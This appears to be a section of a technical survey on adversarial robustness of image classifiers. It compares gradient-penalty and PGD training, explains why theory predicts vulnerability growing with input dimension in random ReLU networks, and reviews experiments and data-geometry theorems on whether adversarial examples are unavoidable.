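The closest test of the claim on a large network is in an appendix by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained the same transformer with FGSM from a random starting point. At epoch 43 of 100, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.8 points below that of the penalised network. FGSM training then failed through catastrophic overfitting, while penalty training did not. The two methods therefore produced very different networks in the end, although their robustness had been nearly equal for over 40 epochs.

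Averages over the clean images can hide such differences. The penalised and PGD-trained transformers had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and their gradient sizes followed the edges in the images equally closely. But as the input moved towards an attacked image, the penalised network's loss started lower than the PGD-trained network's and ended higher. On misclassified clean images, the PGD-trained network had mostly large gradients, while a more heavily penalised transformer had many small ones.

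### Smooth activations and kinks

The transformer result raises the question of why earlier penalties did worse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. After a short adjustment, they trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty or with PGD. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

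| Activation | Gradient penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9%, 6.8% | 59.5%, 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3%, 30.0% | 59.3%, 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8%, 30.6% | 60.6%, 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised accuracy under attack by 23 points for the penalised network but by only one point for the PGD-trained network.

A one-dimensional example shows why a penalty at a single point copes badly with kinks. Suppose that moving the input by δ raises the loss by

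0.1δ + 5 · max(0, δ − 1)

The slope is 0.1 up to a distance of 1 and 5.1 beyond it. At a budget of 2, the penalty formula predicts a rise of 0.2, but the true rise is 5.2. The penalty would be the same if the slope beyond 1 were 50.1 instead of 5.1, so training on it does nothing to remove the steep part. FGSM lands beyond the kink, so its loss includes the full rise.

Replacing max(0, z) with the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ) spreads out the bend and makes the slope at the clean input 1.4. Most of that slope comes from the steep part, so the penalty can now reduce it. Smoothness helps only when the bend is near the clean input. If the steep part began at a distance of 10, it would add just 0.0002 to the slope there.

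This can't be the whole explanation, because a network that was flat at its training images and steep nearby would still classify clean images well. The penalised ReLU network got only 17% of them right, so the training had failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues blame the optimisation. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input depend only on the weights. Changing a unit's offset can switch it on or off and make these derivatives jump, but the gradient of the penalty doesn't account for the switch. An update can therefore raise the penalty when it should lower it. GeLU and SiLU units switch gradually, so the gradient accounts for the change.

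ReLU does not always cause such a failure. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully trained ReLU networks with gradient penalties, as did Finlay and Oberman on CIFAR-10. Whether training fails may also depend on the penalty's strength, the network's depth and the training recipe. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even with smooth activations, training could crash without an adaptive optimiser and a very small initial learning rate.

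### A few directions in place of the gradient

These results all predate 2025. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim tested a different local penalty, which needs no input gradients. At each hidden layer, they take the change that ReLU makes to the layer's values and pass it through the later layers without their ReLUs. This gives a direction in the space of class scores. The penalty measures how much the prediction changes when the scores move in that direction. Their MNIST network has seven such directions once they rewrite its pooling layers in terms of ReLU.

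Like a gradient penalty, this penalty uses only information from the clean input, but its directions don't depend on the correct label. It is therefore relevant to the wider question of how far a local penalty can replace a search for bad perturbations.

Johnson and Rim compared the gradient penalty with three-step and forty-step PGD training. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, using ℓ2 budgets relative to the length of the image. Up to a relative budget of 0.02, the three networks differed by at most 14 of the 10,000 test images. At 0.15, the penalised network had 60.3% accuracy and the forty-step network had 76.0%. They attribute the growing gap to larger perturbations leaving the region that the directions describe.

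The agreement at small budgets is less impressive than it looks, because at 0.01 an ordinary network reached 99.17% and the forty-step network 99.20%, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve. A fairer measure divides the penalty's gain over ordinary training by the gain from multi-step training. It also applies to the two earlier studies. For Finlay and Oberman, the table uses the stronger penalty and the better PGD network at each budget.

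| Study and data | Attack budget | Ordinary | Penalty | Multi-step | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.2% | 81.5% | 83.2% | 97% |
| | 8/255 | 1.1% | 41.3% | 54.0% | 76% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet | 1/255 | 0% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 99% |
| | 4/255 | 0% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 92% |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 0.02, relative ℓ2 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 99.02% | 87% |
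| | 0.075, relative ℓ2 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 79% |
| | 0.15, relative ℓ2 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 76.0% | 73% |

The share falls as the budget grows in all three studies, as one would expect if the penalties miss what happens away from the clean input. On MNIST, the share drops only from 87% to 73%, while the raw gap grows from 0.05 points to nearly 16.

Locality may not be the only cause on MNIST either. Johnson and Rim took the perturbations that AutoAttack found for an ordinary network and removed their components along the seven matching input directions. The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. The matching directions capture much of what makes the perturbations harmful, but about a third of the successful attacks still work without them, so a penalty on these directions would leave some weaknesses at any budget.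 The study used a single simple dataset, and the penalised network was the best of 25 random starts, so small differences in its results mean little.

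## Why the formula predicts more vulnerability in higher dimension

By the first-order formula, the damage from an ℓ∞ attack is ε‖g‖₁, a sum with one term per input coordinate. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 coordinates, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If the typical entry of the input gradient stayed the same size, an attack with the same ε would do 49 times the damage. In a network with freshly initialised weights, the entries shrink as the number of coordinates grows, but too slowly to offset the extra terms.

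### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument using a linear model. If the d weights have average absolute size m, the sign step changes the score by εmd. The budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can change each added coordinate by ε and still change the others by the full ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the precision of a digital image as an example. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the pixel range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. But these changes add up in a linear score when they all push it the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to the signal that lines up with its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

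The linear argument does not require depth, and it explains why a shallow softmax classifier on MNIST had an error rate of 99.9% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. A common guess at the time was that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

The argument requires the change to each pixel to match the sign of the loss gradient there, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

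### One neuron with random weights

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks as d grows, so the product εmd grows more slowly than d. Standard initialisation, the random choice of weights before training, gives a neuron's weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps its output about the same size however many inputs there are. The typical weight therefore shrinks like 1/√d, and the effect of the attack grows like √d.

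Take a single neuron connected to all d inputs, with Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance 1/d. The average absolute weight is √(2/(πd)), so the sign step changes the output by

ε‖w‖₁ ≈ ε · d · √(2/(πd)) = ε√(2d/π)

If each coordinate instead moves by ε in a random direction, the typical change is ε‖w‖₂, which is about ε for every d. With ε = 8/255:

| Number of inputs | Aligned change | Random-sign change |
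|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 | 9.7 | 0.03 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the clean output of this neuron has a typical size of at most 1 for any d. The aligned change is therefore larger than the typical output for CIFAR-10-sized inputs, and about ten times as large as the typical output for ImageNet-sized inputs.

The correction from d to √d changes less than it seems to, because the sign of the output depends only on the ratio of the aligned change to the clean output. That ratio grows like √d whether or not the weights shrink as the input grows. If the weights kept their CIFAR-10 size as the input grew to 150,528 coordinates, the aligned change would be 68 instead of 9.7, but the clean output would also be seven times as large.

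To keep the damage constant as d grows, the typical gradient entry would have to shrink like 1/d, but standard initialisation shrinks it only like 1/√d.

### The budget in other norms

For budgets in other norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the budget grow with the dimension:

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

A perturbation that moves every coordinate by ε_∞ has ℓp size ε_p = d^(1/p)·ε_∞. If a typical gradient entry has magnitude s, the dual norm ‖g‖_q is about d^(1/q)·s. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the product ε_p‖g‖_q is about ε_∞·d·s for every p. With s proportional to 1/√d, the damage grows like √d in every norm.

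For the Gaussian neuron, the numbers are:

| Norm of the budget | Budget at d = 3,072 | Change in output | Budget at d = 150,528 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1.4 | 0.031 | 9.7 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| ℓ1 | 96 | 6.5 | 4,722 | 56 |

The change in output grows sevenfold in the first two rows. It grows slightly more in the last row, because the largest of many Gaussian weights slowly increases relative to the typical weight as the number of weights grows.

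The growth comes from the network under an ℓ∞ budget, but entirely from rescaling the budget with dimension under an ℓ2 budget. Because ‖w‖₂ is about 1 in every dimension, a fixed ℓ2 budget would do the same damage at any image size. With a fixed ℓ1 budget, the damage would fall as the image size grows.

The rescaling is therefore an assumption about which perturbations people would find equally hard to see. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend it because they think the eye responds to the signal-to-noise ratio ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂. Natural images have similar statistics at every resolution, so ‖x‖₂ grows like √d, and ‖δ‖₂ can grow equally fast without changing the ratio. They acknowledge that the eye's sensitivity also depends on how finely the perturbation varies across the image, and that finding a norm that matches human perception is a separate research problem.

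The defence works for p = 2 and above but fails for p = 1. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget on one coordinate, so a budget of 96 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 96, 55 times the matching ℓ2 budget. This perturbation would also change one colour value by 96 times its full range. The lemma that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use overstates the permitted ℓ1 budget by a factor of √d. If the signal-to-noise ratio limits the attacker, the ℓ1 budget can grow only in proportion to √d, and the damage stays nearly constant.

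### From one neuron to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the single-neuron result to deep ReLU networks under five assumptions:

- each ReLU is active half of the time, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice;
- every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron (this is He initialisation, and the 2 makes up for the half of the signal that ReLU removes);
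- weights in different layers are independent;
- different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks with a cross-entropy loss. The entries of the input gradient shrink like 1/√d, so ‖g‖_q scales like d^(1/q − 1/2). With the rescaled budget, the first-order damage therefore grows like √d. Theorem 5 extends this to any feedforward ReLU network with a symmetry property, which requires that the paths from each input coordinate to the output pass through neurons with the same collection of input counts. Without the symmetry, the result still holds for ℓ2. Corollary 6 applies Theorem 5 to any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, including convolutions that skip positions to shrink the image. Convolutional networks satisfy the symmetry except near the image border.

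In the proof, the derivative of a class score with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all the paths from that coordinate to the score, where each active path contributes the product of its weights. The products along different paths are uncorrelated, so squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms and leaves one squared product per path. A neuron with n inputs contributes a factor of 1/n to this average, which is the variance of the weight, 2/n, times the probability that its ReLU is active, ½.

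With hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, 5,000 paths lead from each input coordinate to the output. Each contributes (1/d)(1/100)(1/50), so the total is 1/d and the sizes of the hidden layers cancel. (A class score has no ReLU after it, which changes the total by a constant factor of 2.)

In a general network, a random walk can start at the output and move backwards, choosing among the current neuron's inputs with equal probability. The probability of following a particular path is the product of the factors 1/n along it. Every walk ends at an input coordinate, so these probabilities add up to 1 over all paths. By symmetry, each of the d coordinates has total probability 1/d. The typical derivative is therefore of order 1/√d, whatever the architecture.

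For fully connected networks, the assumption about ReLU does not change the gradient's distribution, although it looks the most doubtful of the assumptions because the weights determine which units are active. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) prove in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that if the weights are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, the gradient at any fixed nonzero input has exactly the distribution it would have if a fair coin switched each unit on or off. This is because reversing the signs of all the weights into a unit switches it between active and inactive, and under a symmetric distribution both versions are equally likely.

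The last step goes from the class scores to the loss, whose gradient is a weighted combination of the score gradients. The correct class has weight 1 − P, where P is the probability the network gives it, and each other class is weighted by its own probability. For an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, this weighting multiplies the typical gradient entry by about 0.95. For a network that gives the correct class 0.99, the factor is at most 0.014. The √d law for the loss therefore applies when comparing networks of equal confidence.

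Two common components, residual connections and average pooling, don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Residual connections add a layer's input directly to its output, with a fixed weight of 1 where the assumptions require a random one. Average pooling replaces a block of n values by their mean, so its weights are 1/n, smaller than the usual 1/√n. A separate theorem shows that average pooling shrinks the gradients of the class scores. Three layers that each average blocks of 2 by 2 divide the typical gradient entry by 8. If such layers alone reduced the image to a single position, the typical entry would shrink like 1/d, and the dependence on dimension would disappear. The theorem does not cover the clean scores, which averaging may also shrink. In trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average pooling helped less than the theorem predicts.

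### When a large gradient changes the label

A large gradient alone doesn't mean that a label will change because, as in logistic regression, scaling up the last layer's weights enlarges the gradients of the scores without changing any prediction. To change the label, an attack has to close the gap between the scores, and the scores have to keep moving at roughly their initial rate until the gap closes.

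A series of theorems on networks with random weights addresses both points. The network has a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The input x is fixed, and the attacker moves along the gradient of f, with the perturbation measured in the ℓ2 norm.

Bartlett and colleagues explain why a short step should be enough to bring the output to zero. In a ReLU network without offsets, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The gradient points in a random direction, and in d dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖∇f‖‖x‖/√d. If f were linear, a step of length |f|/‖∇f‖, or about ‖x‖/√d, would therefore be enough. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that for a random linear function, no attack can succeed with a much shorter step.

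The argument must still account for how the gradient changes as the input moves. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Gradient flow follows the gradient as it turns, so the proof only has to show that the gradient doesn't become too short. Some units switch off along the path, but enough stay active in each layer to keep the gradient's length above a constant.

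A single step follows one fixed direction, so it relies on the gradient hardly changing along the way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that this condition holds for random two-layer networks. If the input is scaled to length √d, so that its coordinates have typical size 1, the output and the length of the gradient are both of constant order. For smooth activations, the second derivative in every direction is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient changes by only about 1/√d over a step of constant length. For ReLU networks, they also show that one direction, independent of the input, can replace the gradient.

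Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by proving that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input.

| Theorem | Network | Condition on width | Attack | Length relative to ‖x‖ |
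|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | gradient flow | 1/√d, up to logarithms |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, smooth activation | less than exponential in d | one step | constant/√d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | from about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) | one step | constant/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step | constant/√d |
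| Montanari and Wu | two layers, general activation | grows with d, no upper limit | one step | slightly more than 1/√d |

The constants depend on the allowed probability of failure, and in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem they also grow exponentially with depth. "Slightly more" means 1/√d times a factor that must grow without bound but can grow arbitrarily slowly. Montanari and Wu also announce a version for more layers.

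Their proof shows that, for two-layer ReLU networks with very many inputs and hidden units, a gradient step of length r flips the sign of the output with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −r and r. That is 68% for r = 1 and 95% for r = 2. An input with 3,072 coordinates has length 55 on this scale, so a step of length 2 is 3.6% of its length. For an input with 150,528 coordinates, the same step is 0.5% of its length.

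These results hold in the limit of large d. For finite networks with a Lipschitz activation, Montanari and Wu bound the chance that the attack fails, but their bound contains a term proportional to d^(−1/4). The factor d^(−1/4) is 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, and they don't specify the constant that multiplies it. The guarantee may therefore be weak at realistic sizes even if the attack works well.

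FGSM uses the signs of the gradient's entries, so it moves in a different direction from the gradient. When the entries look Gaussian, a sign step gains about 80% as much, to first order, as a gradient step of the same ℓ2 length. The proofs of Bubeck and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues control the gradient in every direction around the input, so they also cover a sign step about 25% longer than the gradient step. The proof of Montanari and Wu controls the gradient only along its own direction.

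None of these theorems confirms that the loss keeps rising in proportion to √d at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. FGSM with budget ε moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, which stays a fixed fraction of ‖x‖ as d grows, while the theorems apply only to steps that become negligible relative to ‖x‖. The attacker can take such a smaller step within the budget, so the theorems still guarantee a changed label when d is large enough. How much the loss rises beyond the point where the label changes remains an open question.

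Later papers studied random convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that, for certain S-shaped activations, adversarial examples exist when a random convolutional layer feeds into any layered network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that one gradient step finds adversarial examples at the shorter distance of order ‖x‖/√d, if the depth is fixed and the width doesn't grow too much from layer to layer.

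### Very deep networks

The result needs some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers is at least d³ and the layers are suitably wide, a random ReLU network is almost constant. With probability at least 0.9, its output varies by only a fraction of order √(log d/d) over all inputs of length 1. The network gives every input the same label, so it has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

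This happens because random ReLU layers shrink the angle between different inputs. Two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and 60 degrees apart after two. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction.

Theorem 4 nevertheless gives this network the same typical gradient as a shallow one, because the path count doesn't depend on depth. The two results are compatible only if the gradient changes direction over very short distances, so that large slopes never add up to a large change in output. The penalty formula would therefore predict high vulnerability for a network whose label no perturbation can change. This is an extreme case, with over 28 billion layers for a CIFAR-10-sized input, but it shows that the √d law for gradients does not by itself imply one for vulnerability.

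### What training can change

All of these results assume random weights, but training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test with trained networks of 2 to 8 layers that separated even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image to length 28, and for most images gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long. This is within a modest factor of the predicted ‖x‖/√d = 1, but the test used only one input dimension, so it can't show how vulnerability changes with d.

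Montanari and Wu mention a 2022 theorem that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable when the number of training examples is at most √d. For CIFAR-10 that limit is 55 examples, but the training set has 50,000.

Training can also leave part of the random initialization unchanged. In a fully connected first layer, each update to a unit's weights is a combination of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes unless training includes weight decay. An attacker can exploit that part by moving the input off the subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies this case.

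However, larger images do not necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable. For example, we can enlarge CIFAR-10 images by replacing every pixel with 49 copies. If we divide each weight of a linear classifier by 49 and assign the result to every copy, the clean score and ‖w‖₁ are unchanged, so the classifier is no more vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack than before. Standard initialisation makes the typical weight only 7 times smaller, so ‖w‖₁ starts about 7 times larger, and the theorems do not determine how much of that increase training removes.

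## Does vulnerability grow with dimension in trained networks?

The √d theorems apply to networks with random weights. To test whether vulnerability also grows with dimension after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a square block. The largest images have 196,608 input coordinates, 64 times as many as the originals, but contain no new information.

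They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. Every network had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. They used dilated convolutions, which read pixels spaced some distance apart, so that the filters covered the same part of the picture at every size. They attacked held-out test images with PGD at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one 8-bit level.

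### Enlarged CIFAR-10 images

After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on the test images still grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it. If the norm were strictly proportional to √d, it would be eight times larger for 256×256 images than for 32×32 images.

PGD training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it. At a given training strength, clean accuracy was the same for all four image sizes. Accuracy hardly changed while PGD training was weak, and began to fall at about the strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared. With PGD training, the networks for large images reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as those for the original images.

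After about 50 epochs, the gradient norms on the training images kept falling and became independent of dimension, even without PGD training. On the test images, they kept rising and scaled like √d, so measuring gradients only on the training set would have suggested that dimension didn't matter.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation. Confidence probably explains part of the gap, because networks are most confident on the images they were trained on, and higher confidence shrinks the gradient. But confidence alone would lower the training gradients at every image size without removing their dependence on √d, unless the networks for larger images were also more confident.

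Training for longer made the problem worse. With little or no PGD training, the test error on the 256-pixel images kept falling, but the test cross-entropy began to rise after about 50 epochs, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping at the lowest test cross-entropy reduced accuracy slightly and made the networks much less vulnerable.

Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested images with real detail. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 larger ones, with about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank the images to produce smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in essentially the same way as before, but this time PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking images before classifying them would therefore be a poor defence, because it removes detail that a robust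 network can use.

### A network that averages the copies

Enlarging an image need not make a classifier more vulnerable. The linear example with 49 copies of each pixel extends to any network. Let f be a classifier for the original images, and let A be the operation that replaces each block of copies by its average. For enlarged images, use the classifier

F(x) = f(Ax)

On clean images F gives the same output as f. An attacker who changes each coordinate of the enlarged image by at most ε changes each block's average by at most ε, so f receives an input that an attacker with budget ε could have produced on the original image. Conversely, an attacker can copy any perturbation of the original image into the blocks, and A recovers it unchanged. The two attackers can therefore give f the same set of inputs, so F and f have the same worst-case loss on each image at every ℓ∞ budget, and showing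 this requires no linear approximation.

As in the linear example, the original gradient entry is split equally among the copies, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient doesn't grow. The construction also works for other norms if the budgets are rescaled as in the theorems. For ℓ2, averaging a block of 64 values divides the largest possible length of the perturbation by 8, but the rescaled budget is 8 times larger, so the two factors cancel.

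A network as accurate and robust as the original one therefore exists at every image size. Ordinary training didn't find it, perhaps partly because of the architecture. At 256 pixels, the dilated filters sample pixels eight apart, so they use only one pixel from each block of 64 copies. This means the first layer could not have averaged the copies under any training method. Still, PGD training reached about the same trade-off at every size with the same architecture, so the architecture does allow robust networks.

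Building averaging into the architecture helped only partly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared average pooling with two other ways of shrinking the image inside the network, training 20 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 images of the original size. All three kinds had very similar accuracy, but those with average pooling were the most robust. After training, though, their gradients were about ten times larger than at initialisation, so training had undone much of what the averaging achieved. Ordinary training optimises for accuracy on clean images, which doesn't keep the gradients small.

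### Does the signal grow as fast as the perturbation?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already disputed the link between vulnerability and dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an ℓ∞ attack changes a linear score in proportion to the number of coordinates. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score grows just as fast if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the attack's effect relative to the score stays constant.

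They tested this with threes and sevens from MNIST, enlarged from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation. They added a little random noise to every pixel at both sizes and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between the classes. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. They needed perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits.

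Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and these lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of 0.164 per pixel on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones. The large images have 51 times as many pixels, yet the attack needs almost as large a change per pixel. If vulnerability had grown like √d, a perturbation of length 4.6 would have been enough at both sizes.

The argument needs a stronger assumption than Tanay and Griffin state. With random weights, the attack's effect relative to the clean score grows like √d even if the weights keep the same distribution. The clean score grows as fast as the attack's effect only if the weights align with the image in the same way at every size.

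That happened in their experiment. The weight vector of a support vector machine is a weighted sum of training images, and here it looked like the average three minus the average seven. A neural network instead starts from random weights, and initialisation fixes the scale of its output, so the √d growth is already present when training begins. How vulnerability grows with dimension in a trained network depends on how much of the random part of the weights remains.

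Without weight decay, training never changes the part of a linear unit's weights that is perpendicular to the training images, and this part is large when pixels are copied. Suppose such a unit is trained on the copied CIFAR-10 images at 256 × 256 pixels, starting from random weights of variance 1/d. All 64 copies of a pixel are equal in every training image, so training preserves the initial differences between their weights. These differences don't affect the output for any clean image, but an attacker who changes the copies separately can use them to move the output by about 11 with a budget of 8/255. The typical clean output at initialisation is at most about 1.

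This calculation doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, because they reuse the same weights across the image, but the geometry does. The copied images occupy only 3,072 of 196,608 dimensions, and training on clean images doesn't constrain what the network does in the others. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue more generally that when low-dimensional data lie in a high-dimensional space, an attacker has many directions that lead away from the data, and a classifier that separates the data well can still be wrong about points close to it.

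Tanay and Griffin reach a similar explanation by studying linear classifiers. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary, which barely affects accuracy but brings the boundary very close to the data. In their experiments, weak regularisation allowed strong adversarial examples of this kind, while strong regularisation kept the classifier close to one that compares an image with the average of each class.

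They also describe a classification task with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then also see an image halfway between the classes. High input dimension alone therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable.

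### When the data make adversarial examples unavoidable

In a separate group of theorems, vulnerability comes from the data instead of the network. These theorems apply to any classifier, whatever its architecture or training, and use a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, almost every point lies close to any region that covers at least half of the surface.

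Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two spheres around the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to say which sphere a point comes from. They prove that if a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

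Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With an error rate of 1%, this expression is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

The errors can be extremely rare. In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved only along the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

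The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues obtained a perfect classifier by training a simpler network, with squaring in place of ReLU, on 50 million points. When trained on only a million points, the same design made no errors on random test points but still had adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Their inputs lie in the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class. A random input from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

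1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give this corrected form, which follows from the proof.)

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U = 1, and the probability is over 99% for ε = 1 in any dimension. A perturbation of length 1 has a root-mean-square change per coordinate of 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates. The change per coordinate shrinks like 1/√d, as it does for networks with random weights, but here it shrinks because of how the data is spread.

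The usefulness of the bound depends on U. Suppose a class uses only half of the range of each coordinate, spread evenly over that half. Its density is then 2ⁿ, and the bound is uninformative until πε² reaches about n ln 2. That requires a root-mean-square change of about 0.47 per coordinate, whatever the value of n. This is nearly half of the full range, so the perturbation is not small. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

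Real images are much less spread out than the theorem requires, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this correlation increases with resolution. They conclude that higher resolution should make images easier to classify robustly, and they attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn this into a condition. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most

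C · exp(−an)

for constants C and a > 0, where a depends on the size of the allowed perturbation. The class in the example above meets this condition with a = 0.69. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy tiny regions right next to each other. Pal and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition, which adds that the regions of different classes must be far enough apart.

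### Measurements at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation and vulnerability on real images in June 2026. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated images that the classifier had to trace to one of ten generators (ResynthDB). They shrank large originals to each resolution, so the subject matter stayed the same while the number of pixels changed.

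To measure localisation, they drew the smallest box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary most and least. If the box has volume exp(−λn), its sides have a typical length of exp(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for 32×32 images to 2.91 for 96×96 images, so the typical side length of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

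Part of this rise is probably an artefact. The box has zero volume unless a class has more images than coordinates, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. At 32 pixels, 30,000 is about ten times the number of coordinates, but at 96 pixels it is barely more than the 27,648 coordinates. A box around so few images relative to the number of coordinates tends to be too thin in some directions. The researchers describe the altered images as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of each class.

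At 32 pixels, λ is already 0.80, so the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues requires a mean squared change of about 0.25 per coordinate, while the attacks on these datasets typically needed between 0.0001 and 0.000001. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor rules out adversarial examples on such images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it intractable to determine whether the classes in real images are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

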